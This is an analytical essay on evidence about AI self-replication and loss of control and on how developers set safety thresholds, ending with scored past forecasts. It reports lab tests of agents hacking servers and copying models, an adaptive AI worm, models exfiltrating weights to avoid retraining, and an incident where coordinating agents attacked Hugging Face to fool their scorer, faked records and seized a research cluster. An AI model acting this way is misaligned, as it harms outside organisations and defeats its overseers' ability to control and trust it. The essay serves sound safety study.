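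AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real system would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine it ran on. AISI explains that failing individual tasks is good evidence that a system cannot replicate, but passing all of them would not guarantee that it can. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* notes that AISI also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

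Some RepliBench results also use a generous standard for success. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task groups when a single success in ten attempts counted as a pass. A model with only a 7% chance of success per attempt at each task would score above 50% by that standard.

### A small gain in reliability can reverse the outcome

Suppose an AI system needs five steps to copy itself and gets each step right 60% of the time. One attempt then succeeds about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If each copy makes ten attempts before someone shuts it down, it produces about 0.8 new copies on average, so the population dies out. At 70% a step, one attempt succeeds about 17% of the time, each copy produces about 1.7 new copies on average, and the population grows.

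| Success at each step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | New copies per copy | Size of the tenth generation, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8% | 0.78 | 8 |
| 63% | 9.9% | 0.99 | 93 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 1.68 | About 18,000 |

Raising the success rate per step from 60% to 70% makes each step only one-sixth more reliable, but because the gain applies to all five steps, it more than doubles the number of new copies. The difference compounds with each generation. Someone who tracked only the success rate per step would see steady progress on both sides of the threshold, which is about 63%. That figure is close to AISI's 60% only by coincidence, because the numbers of steps and attempts in this example are invented.

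The calculation depends on several unstated assumptions. One is that attempts are independent, but a system that fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge may fail the same way ten times. Two others are that every copy is as capable as the original and that there is always another suitable computer to attack. Real networks have a limited number of vulnerable machines, and defenders can fix a weakness everywhere once they have found it.

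The assumption of ten attempts matters as much as the system's skill. If defenders shut each copy down after five attempts, or if only half the copies try, the 70% system produces only 0.84 new copies per copy and dies out. Chance also matters when there are few copies. Even at 1.68 new copies per copy, the descendants of a single copy would die out about 27% of the time.

### Programs that break in and copy themselves

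In May 2026 Air and colleagues, of Palisade Research, tested whether AI agents could break into a deliberately weak server and get a working copy of an AI model running on it. The table gives the results for three Claude models, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Broke in | Copied the model across | Got the copy working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
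| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

All three models could break in. The rise from 6% to 81% came from the later steps, where AISI had found performance weakest a few months earlier. But the Claude models installed one of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than copying themselves, because users have no access to Claude's weights, the numbers that make up a model. Anyone can download the Qwen model's weights.

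That Qwen model could also copy itself. It succeeded in 19% of its attempts on a first server, its copies in 9% of theirs on a second, and the next generation in 6% on a third set of targets. This decline is a reason to doubt any calculation that assumes a constant success rate, though it does not prove that the copies were less capable, because the targets had different weaknesses. In a separate run, a smaller Qwen model started on one machine and copied itself to three more, across three continents, in under three hours, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

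At a success rate of 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts to replace itself. It might have enough time, since a successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Suitable targets would be much scarcer than time. The test servers had no layers of defence and the agents were given their addresses, and a real target would need powerful chips that few servers have. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

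Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested spread more directly in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop them by fixing the weaknesses those attacks used. Their prototype uses a language model small enough to run on one chip to work out a different attack for each machine. It runs the model on the computers it has taken over, so no AI company can cut it off.

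The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for a week each time. It spread to 20.4 machines on average and went through as many as seven generations of copies. It also read published warnings about three weaknesses that became public only after the model was trained, and used them to exploit those weaknesses. Fixing weaknesses quickly would therefore matter even more against such a worm than it did against earlier ones.

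In *Import AI 467*, Clark multiplies the worm's approximate success rates at three stages (80%, 53% and 88%) and gets about 37% for a complete attack. The worm reached 62% of the machines because different copies kept retrying machines where earlier attacks had failed. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, two independent attempts have a 60% chance of at least one success.

The number of generations is a better guide than the final count to how fast the worm would grow on a larger network. The final count doesn't show this because in any outbreak that stops, the last generation makes no copies, which brings the average number of new copies per copy to just below 1. The average run lasted about five generations, which implies about 1.5 new copies per copy if every copy made the same number. This rough estimate puts the worm above the growth threshold of 1 on this network.

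However, the network was easy to attack, because Guan and colleagues had planted a known type of weakness on every machine and nobody was defending it. They also limited the worm, giving it no means of concealment and building in features to contain it. The experiment is good evidence of capability and of spread under easy conditions, but it doesn't show whether an AI system would try to spread unprompted, because people built the worm to spread. Experts who discussed the Palisade study in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were accordingly more worried about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control on its own.

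### Tests that invite bad behaviour

Researchers study propensity by putting a model in a situation where copying itself would be useful and seeing whether it does. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In another experiment, by Meinke and colleagues (2024), models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers would replace them.

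The trigger in the first experiment raised the rate of attempts at least 70-fold, so the number of attempts in real use depends heavily on how often systems encounter anything like it. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains such a trigger and the model responds to it half the time. A million tasks would then produce about 50 attempts, but far fewer if none contained the trigger. The experiments estimate how often the model responds to the trigger, but not how often real tasks contain it.

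This weakness affects the whole field. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and found none whose results were highly likely to hold outside the test. They rate loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They call the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies they assessed on it disagree. Their evidence was also weaker because the review only covers models available up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement that Air and colleagues measured.

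Uuk and colleagues also note that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour under realistic conditions. Releasing a worm on the open internet would be a much better experiment than releasing it on an isolated network, but nobody should do that. Most evidence from real conditions therefore comes from accidents.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the largest known accident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

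Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the code for any task. From a published description of the test, they had concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. METR infers that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, rather than to find the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

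Nobody had asked the agents to communicate, attack another company or tamper with their records, so the incident is better evidence than the laboratory tests of how AI systems tend to behave. However, the test required hacking, OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards, and the model behind most of the activity was unusually persistent. OpenAI also found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that the training had rewarded it.

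The agents' circumstances seem to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small share used the board. But of the 533 that were active there before the attack, over 90% joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR's report describes one that refused to take part after judging the activity malicious.

### How it ended

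On 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR does not know why. The attack had also revealed little useful information about the scoring, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

OpenAI had not yet realised that its own agents were responsible. The agents went on to attack its internal network and gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start stopping the test runs, and on 20 July it identified their connection to Hugging Face. It then locked away the weights of the main model and delayed some of its training.

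The agents had already recovered from one interruption. OpenAI's models had been leaving messages for one another since May. In early July their activity crashed the software they were using as a message board, and the messages disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt it. By 8 July the agents had a new board. This is some evidence of persistence, but OpenAI was repairing an outage and did not yet know what the board was for. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". The monitors that read agents' reasoning were also not running on these tests. The incident therefore shows how long agents can continue when hardly anyone is trying to stop them, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if people tried.

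The incident is also not evidence of unstoppable spread. The number of agents on the board grew because OpenAI launched more of them on 10 and 11 July and because agents already running discovered the board. The agents controlled other companies' machines, but this did not keep the attack going after their own runs ended. Uuk and colleagues cite a scale on which loss of control is "strict" only if the harm is both severe and hard to interrupt. The incident did not meet the second condition.

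A goal did spread from agent to agent. OpenAI lists agents' adoption of one another's goals among the causes, which the copying formula does not account for. When a company already runs thousands of agents, one agent can recruit others without copying anything. This kind of spread is easier to stop in one respect, because the company can end all the runs, but it has to notice the problem first.

### Why some call it a warning shot

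OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no person directed. A few months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had concluded that current systems could not combine the necessary capabilities over long periods in real environments. The incident undercuts that conclusion, because in July agents did this for several days, although hundreds of them had to pool their work.

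In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, compares the incident with the typical cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. She feels that the incident is more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which could then draw in each new model the company builds.

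Her figure is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. She also exaggerates the change by comparing a typical case from the earlier period with the worst publicly known case from the later one. But her point about concealment is strong. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked entries. The ones METR noticed were small, fairly obvious tests meant to fool the scoring program, not people. The agents could have used the same techniques to hide an attack from human investigators. A future incident might therefore be more serious and leave less evidence.

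Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after their developers accidentally left them without proper isolation. The behaviour is therefore not unique to one company's training, but a handful of incidents can't show how often it happens without a count of the runs in which it didn't. METR's inquiry could not establish a rate for OpenAI. The investigators had no access to the main model, relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the records, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. The reruns could show how often the same model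 would attack an outside company when its task is possible, its safeguards are on and nobody has asked it to hack anything.

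## How developers decide that an early sign requires action

When OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, they had to judge on the spot whether it was serious enough to stop a test. AI companies write safety frameworks to settle part of that question in advance. A framework names a harm, describes the ability an AI system would need to cause it, and commits the company to certain actions once a model has that ability. This level of ability is called a capability threshold.

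OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it would make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger, in which case OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

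Nobody can test directly whether a model would help kill thousands of people, so OpenAI runs automated tests on easier tasks. For each test, it chooses a score in advance that would suggest the model may have reached the real threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can run slower, more expensive checks, such as attempts by human experts or a laboratory study. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A high score therefore does not trigger action automatically.

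### Leaving a margin

The easier tests have to raise the alarm before a model becomes dangerous, because models keep improving between tests and safeguards take time to build. If an ability doubles at a steady rate, then:

alarm level = danger level / 2^((time between tests + time to prepare) / doubling time)

Suppose a model would become dangerous once it could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. Its developer tests every two months and needs four months to prepare safeguards. If the length of task the model can complete doubles every four months, the developer needs a margin of one and a half doublings, and should start preparing safeguards when a test shows the model can complete tasks of about 14 hours. If the length doubles every three months, the developer should start at 10 hours.

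The margin also has to allow for improvements in the software used with a model. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of finished models. In the 14-hour example, better software that tripled the length of task a model can complete would use up the whole margin without a new model.

### Why easy tests stop being informative

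A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model is safe. A model that can't exploit a software flaw someone has already described is unlikely to find and exploit an unknown one. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose every dangerous model passes a test and 10% of harmless models do. A dangerous model is then 10 times as likely to pass as a harmless one. If 95% of harmless models pass a few years later, a dangerous model is only about 1.05 times as likely to pass. A failure would still rule out danger, but very few new models would fail.

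At that point the developer can no longer show that a model is safe, but it hasn't shown that the model is dangerous either. OpenAI avoided this problem for years because, as it wrote in 2025, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to release. Once those limitations are gone, two companies with the same test results can make opposite decisions, depending largely on whether they require proof of danger to stop or proof of safety to continue.

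### How probable the danger has to be

A developer can decide without proof of either kind if it is willing to compare costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose a needless restriction costs 1 and a missed danger costs 50, in any units. Restricting the model has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, because the restriction is needless only if the model is harmless. Carrying on has an expected cost of 50*p*. Restricting is the better choice if:

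50*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/51, or about 2%

The threshold changes with either cost.

| Cost of a needless restriction | Cost of a missed danger | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.2% |

Two people could both accept Christiano's estimate of a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year and still disagree about whether to restrict development. Someone who thinks missing the danger would be 50 times as bad as a needless restriction should favour the restriction, while someone who thinks it would be ten times as bad should oppose it. More tests would make them agree only if the results moved the probability below 2% or above 9%.

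The downsides of restricting a model, and of not restricting it, are hard to agree on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra compute. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards may stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Restrictions can also keep a useful tool from people who defend computer systems. But anyone who treats human extinction as infinitely bad would have to restrict every model whose risk is above zero, so this view doesn't help developers choose which models to restrict.

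The last two rows of the table support escalating in stages. Extra monitoring may be worthwhile at a probability of 0.2%, while a complete halt that costs a hundred times as much is worthwhile only above 17%. This assumes that either measure would prevent the harm entirely.

The rule also produces many false alarms by design. If a developer restricts models that each have a 2% chance of being dangerous, about 49 in 50 of those restrictions will prove unnecessary. An unnecessary restriction is therefore not, on its own, evidence of bad judgement.

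### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used this kind of escalation on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its upcoming model, Astra. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

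The conclusion rested on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. OpenAI had not found that Astra was Critical, but it immediately paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning in training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, added that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. These delays were partly a response to the Hugging Face attack, not only to the Astra results.

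OpenAI spent the next weeks looking for stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. That result was inconclusive because the flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

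On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. The unknown flaws are much better evidence than the perfect score, since Astra could not have memorised them. The decision still involved some judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" critical systems and the announcement describes one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only that February, so it had about seven months to prepare between the two levels.

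OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were good enough for a release that initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its refusals, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would still have almost a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, so OpenAI also uses separate systems to detect misuse. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol targeted the surrounding computer systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. This result is weaker evidence about new situations, because OpenAI based the tests on a single past incident.

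The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified the safeguards that level needs, which the framework itself did not do. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Constantin reported that it was still rewriting the document in mid-August. OpenAI set new requirements for its training systems, judged that it had met them, and restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. Those requirements may have been good, but outsiders could not hold OpenAI to a standard because it had not yet written one.

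According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on 20 September a model in training exploited a misconfigured address-lookup system and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI then held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it tended to behave, which the capability thresholds, including the Critical level, do not cover. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model did not stay reliably enough within what users had authorised, or describe its own work well enough. Jain described a trade-off in which training a model to keep going when it meets an obstacle may also make it more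 inclined to go beyond its instructions.

A Critical rating does not keep a model off the market for long if its developer trusts the safeguards. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a second Critical model in late October to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers, at half the price of the model it replaced. Eight weeks earlier, only OpenAI's new flagship had reached that level.

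In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases put more of the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed.

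### The biology precaution and the trial of novices

OpenAI had already acted on incomplete evidence in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer, as having High capability in biology as a precaution. It had not shown that the agent could give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon.

Taken alone, the completion rates in a trial conducted that summer suggest that the precaution was unnecessary. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the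 three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

So few people succeeded in either group that the comparison is very imprecise. The 95% interval includes effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

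The counts of four and five are about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds. By Bayes' rule, someone who had considered those two possibilities equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 29%. The other results favour AI slightly. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis that the researchers ran after seeing the data estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

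The trial also addressed a different question from the one OpenAI had to decide. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among the models. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. A determined attacker might get much more help, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. But participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so success in the trial would not have meant that a novice could make a weapon.

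The trial still makes it less likely that mid-2025 models give ordinary novices a very large benefit, and it shows that high scores on written biology tests can overstate how much a model helps in the lab. But OpenAI had to decide whether to take the precaution in July 2025, with what it knew then. Whether that decision was sensible depends on how probable the danger looked at the time and on the costs, and the trial did not measure either.

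### A doubled pace of progress

Thresholds for self-improvement raise a timing problem. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling in the company's overall pace of progress. This measures the outcome people fear, whereas a count of AI-written code would measure only one possible cause. But acceleration can be hard to see at first, and the company has to wait to learn whether it is sustained.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives an idea of how long it would take to detect faster progress. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a doubled pace would add an extra 1.25 points a month. The 90% interval for a leading model is about three points either way, so the extra gain would take nearly two and a half months to match the error in a single score. Showing that the new pace had lasted would take longer.

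If growth is explosive, those months matter a great deal. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which AI has taken over all research, progress is twice as fast after about nine months and ten times as fast after about 17. If Anthropic needed another six months to confirm the doubling, progress would by then be more than five times as fast as at the start. If acceleration instead faded after the first doubling, the same delay would do little harm.

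OpenAI has an even later signal for its Critical level of self-improvement, which is AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. In the same calculation, the pace reaches five times its starting level after 15 months and 25 times after 18. Real delays, such as the months a large training run takes, would slow this down. OpenAI itself calls this signal a lagging indicator. Its framework also includes a leading indicator, an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist, and either indicator is enough to reach the Critical level. A model reaches the High level earlier, when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

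An early sign of this kind helps only if the company knows how it relates to the outcome. Anthropic's estimate of the productivity gain that would double its pace of progress is about eight times Redwood Research's. If Redwood Research is right, an alarm based on Anthropic's estimate would not go off until long after the pace had doubled. In November, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks. This makes the question more pressing, though it does not establish whether the overall pace has doubled too.

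### Pausing while rivals continue

Even a timely warning is useless if the company will not act on it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

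The cost rule can express the reasoning behind this. If a pause prevents only a fraction *f* of the expected harm, because rivals go on to build the same thing, a company should pause only if:

*p* > cost of pausing / (cost of pausing + *f* × cost of the danger)

Suppose a needless pause causes a loss of 1, a missed danger causes a loss of 50, and a pause prevents all the harm. Pausing is then justified once the probability of danger exceeds about 2%. If the pause prevents only a tenth of the harm, that threshold rises to 17%. It rises further if the company also loses ground to rivals by pausing. This argument is sound for a single company, but every company can make it about the others, and then none pauses at a risk that would justify all of them pausing together. The argument is also weaker when the danger comes from inside the company's own laboratory, as it did in the Hugging Face attack,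 because a pause there prevents that harm whatever rivals do.

OpenAI has a related exception for when a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce its own safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The exception is narrower than Anthropic's because it concerns the level of protection and requires OpenAI to confirm what the rival has done.

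Companies have paused even without a binding pledge, as OpenAI did for 11 days. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and told reporters that safety incidents had not prompted the decision. Both pauses were short, and the companies decided when to end them.

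### Shared thresholds and outside evaluators

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed that the whole industry adopt common thresholds. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published eight days earlier. If rivals had to stop at the same points, a pause would prevent more of the harm and a developer would lose less ground by pausing, so pausing would make sense at a lower probability of harm.

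OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of a model's average loss. A loss of 1.95 gives a perplexity of about 7, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity falls smoothly as models grow, so companies could anticipate when a model will reach a threshold. But Pachocki concedes, InfoCom reports, that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains have driven much of the progress since 2024, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI would also use other tests, and would base the first threshold on whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

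OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds. CBS News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside evaluation of the industry's models and that Altman has endorsed the idea. Evaluators who work inside a company can check claims that nobody else can, as METR did at OpenAI and Anthropic. But they depend on the company for access and permission to publish, which limited what METR could examine or report in both cases.

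## How past judgements turned out

Some judgements about early AI systems are now old enough to check. Scoring one requires the forecaster's claim, its deadline, the probability they gave it, and the outcome. A judgement is a hit if the forecaster expected an event and it happened by the deadline, a false alarm if they expected it and it didn't, and a miss if they thought it unlikely and it happened. It is undecided if the deadline hasn't passed or the claim is too vague to check.

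These labels are crude. Somebody who gave an event a 40% chance and somebody who gave it 1% both missed it, but the second was much further out. A finer measure is how much the result should have surprised the forecaster:

surprise in bits = log₂(1 / *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The surprise is 1 bit if *p* was 50%, 2 bits if it was 25%, and 6.6 bits if it was 1%. Over many questions, the better forecaster has the lower total surprise.

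### Three alarms about early systems

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published a paper on chatbots that negotiated over how to divide a few objects, such as books, hats and balls. The chatbots learned from human negotiations and then improved by bargaining with each other. When both kept learning this way, their messages drifted away from normal English because nothing rewarded them for staying readable, so the researchers held one chatbot fixed while the other learned.

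Some weeks later, news sites reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language, and a few wrote that its engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and explained that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI. The chatbots could only haggle, so there was no danger to contain. But their language had drifted from ordinary English, and such drift would matter more in a system whose developers rely on reading its reasoning to supervise it.

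In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Many headlines simply described GPT-2 as an AI that was too dangerous to release.

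OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Criminals later used much stronger models for spam and phishing, but mass propaganda was slower to appear. In a 2021 essay about the next five years, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which *Introducing AI 2027* lists among the few things he got wrong. OpenAI had identified some real dangers, but GPT-2 was too weak to cause much of the harm.

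In March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user supplied a goal, and the model broke it into steps, carried them out with tools such as web search, and decided what to do next. Richards presented it as an experiment in making GPT-4 autonomous. Enthusiasts and some commentators treated it as a step towards AGI. One user gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it looked up powerful weapons and posted on Twitter. This attracted a lot of press coverage.

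Auto-GPT often got stuck repeating itself and rarely finished a complicated task. But the agents that later wrote much of the AI companies' code and broke into Hugging Face used the same basic design, a model running in a loop with tools. The main difference was the model. Anyone who dismissed the design in 2023 because it failed with GPT-4 would have learned more by retesting it with each new model.

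### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble turning their disagreement about sudden progress into a bet. They settled on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six hard problems over two days. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano published in early 2022, sets out the terms.

The main question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025. The time limits and other conditions came from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for such a test. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Yudkowsky objected to the Grand Challenge's requirement that developers make the AI public before the contest, and said his estimate was the chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

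Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, but would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

In 2024, AI systems from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard and solved problem 6. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under Christiano's rule the hardest problem was number 3, which the systems failed to solve. They also exceeded the time limits, taking up to three days on some problems, according to *AI achieves silver medal standard*.

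In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the contest's time limits. Both solved five problems and failed on problem 6, which counted as that year's hardest under the forecast's rule. Christiano had given an 8% chance to an AI reaching gold, which happened, and a 4% chance to one solving the hardest problem, which did not.

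Some readers doubted at first that the result met the terms. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market page, Christiano thought the biggest confusion was between "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO", because he and Yudkowsky had used both. He also worried that if developers took a long time to produce a result, they might have adjusted their system after seeing the problems. The market resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

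Yudkowsky won the bet, but he had also thought gold unlikely. The 169 people who took part in a 2022 forecasting tournament had thought so too, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some were experts on the risks in question, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The tournament's question was not identical to the bet's, so the comparison is approximate.

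| Forecaster | Probability of the gold result | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

Yudkowsky had judged an AI gold twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result favours him by exactly one bit. By Bayes' rule, an observer who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit. One commenter thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too strong a response to a question that neither man had studied much. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change little.

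Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The first change implies that he considered a gold medal about 2.3 times as likely if a sudden takeoff was coming as if it was not. Combined with his 8% forecast, it also implies that four years without a gold medal should have lowered his 30% only to about 28%.

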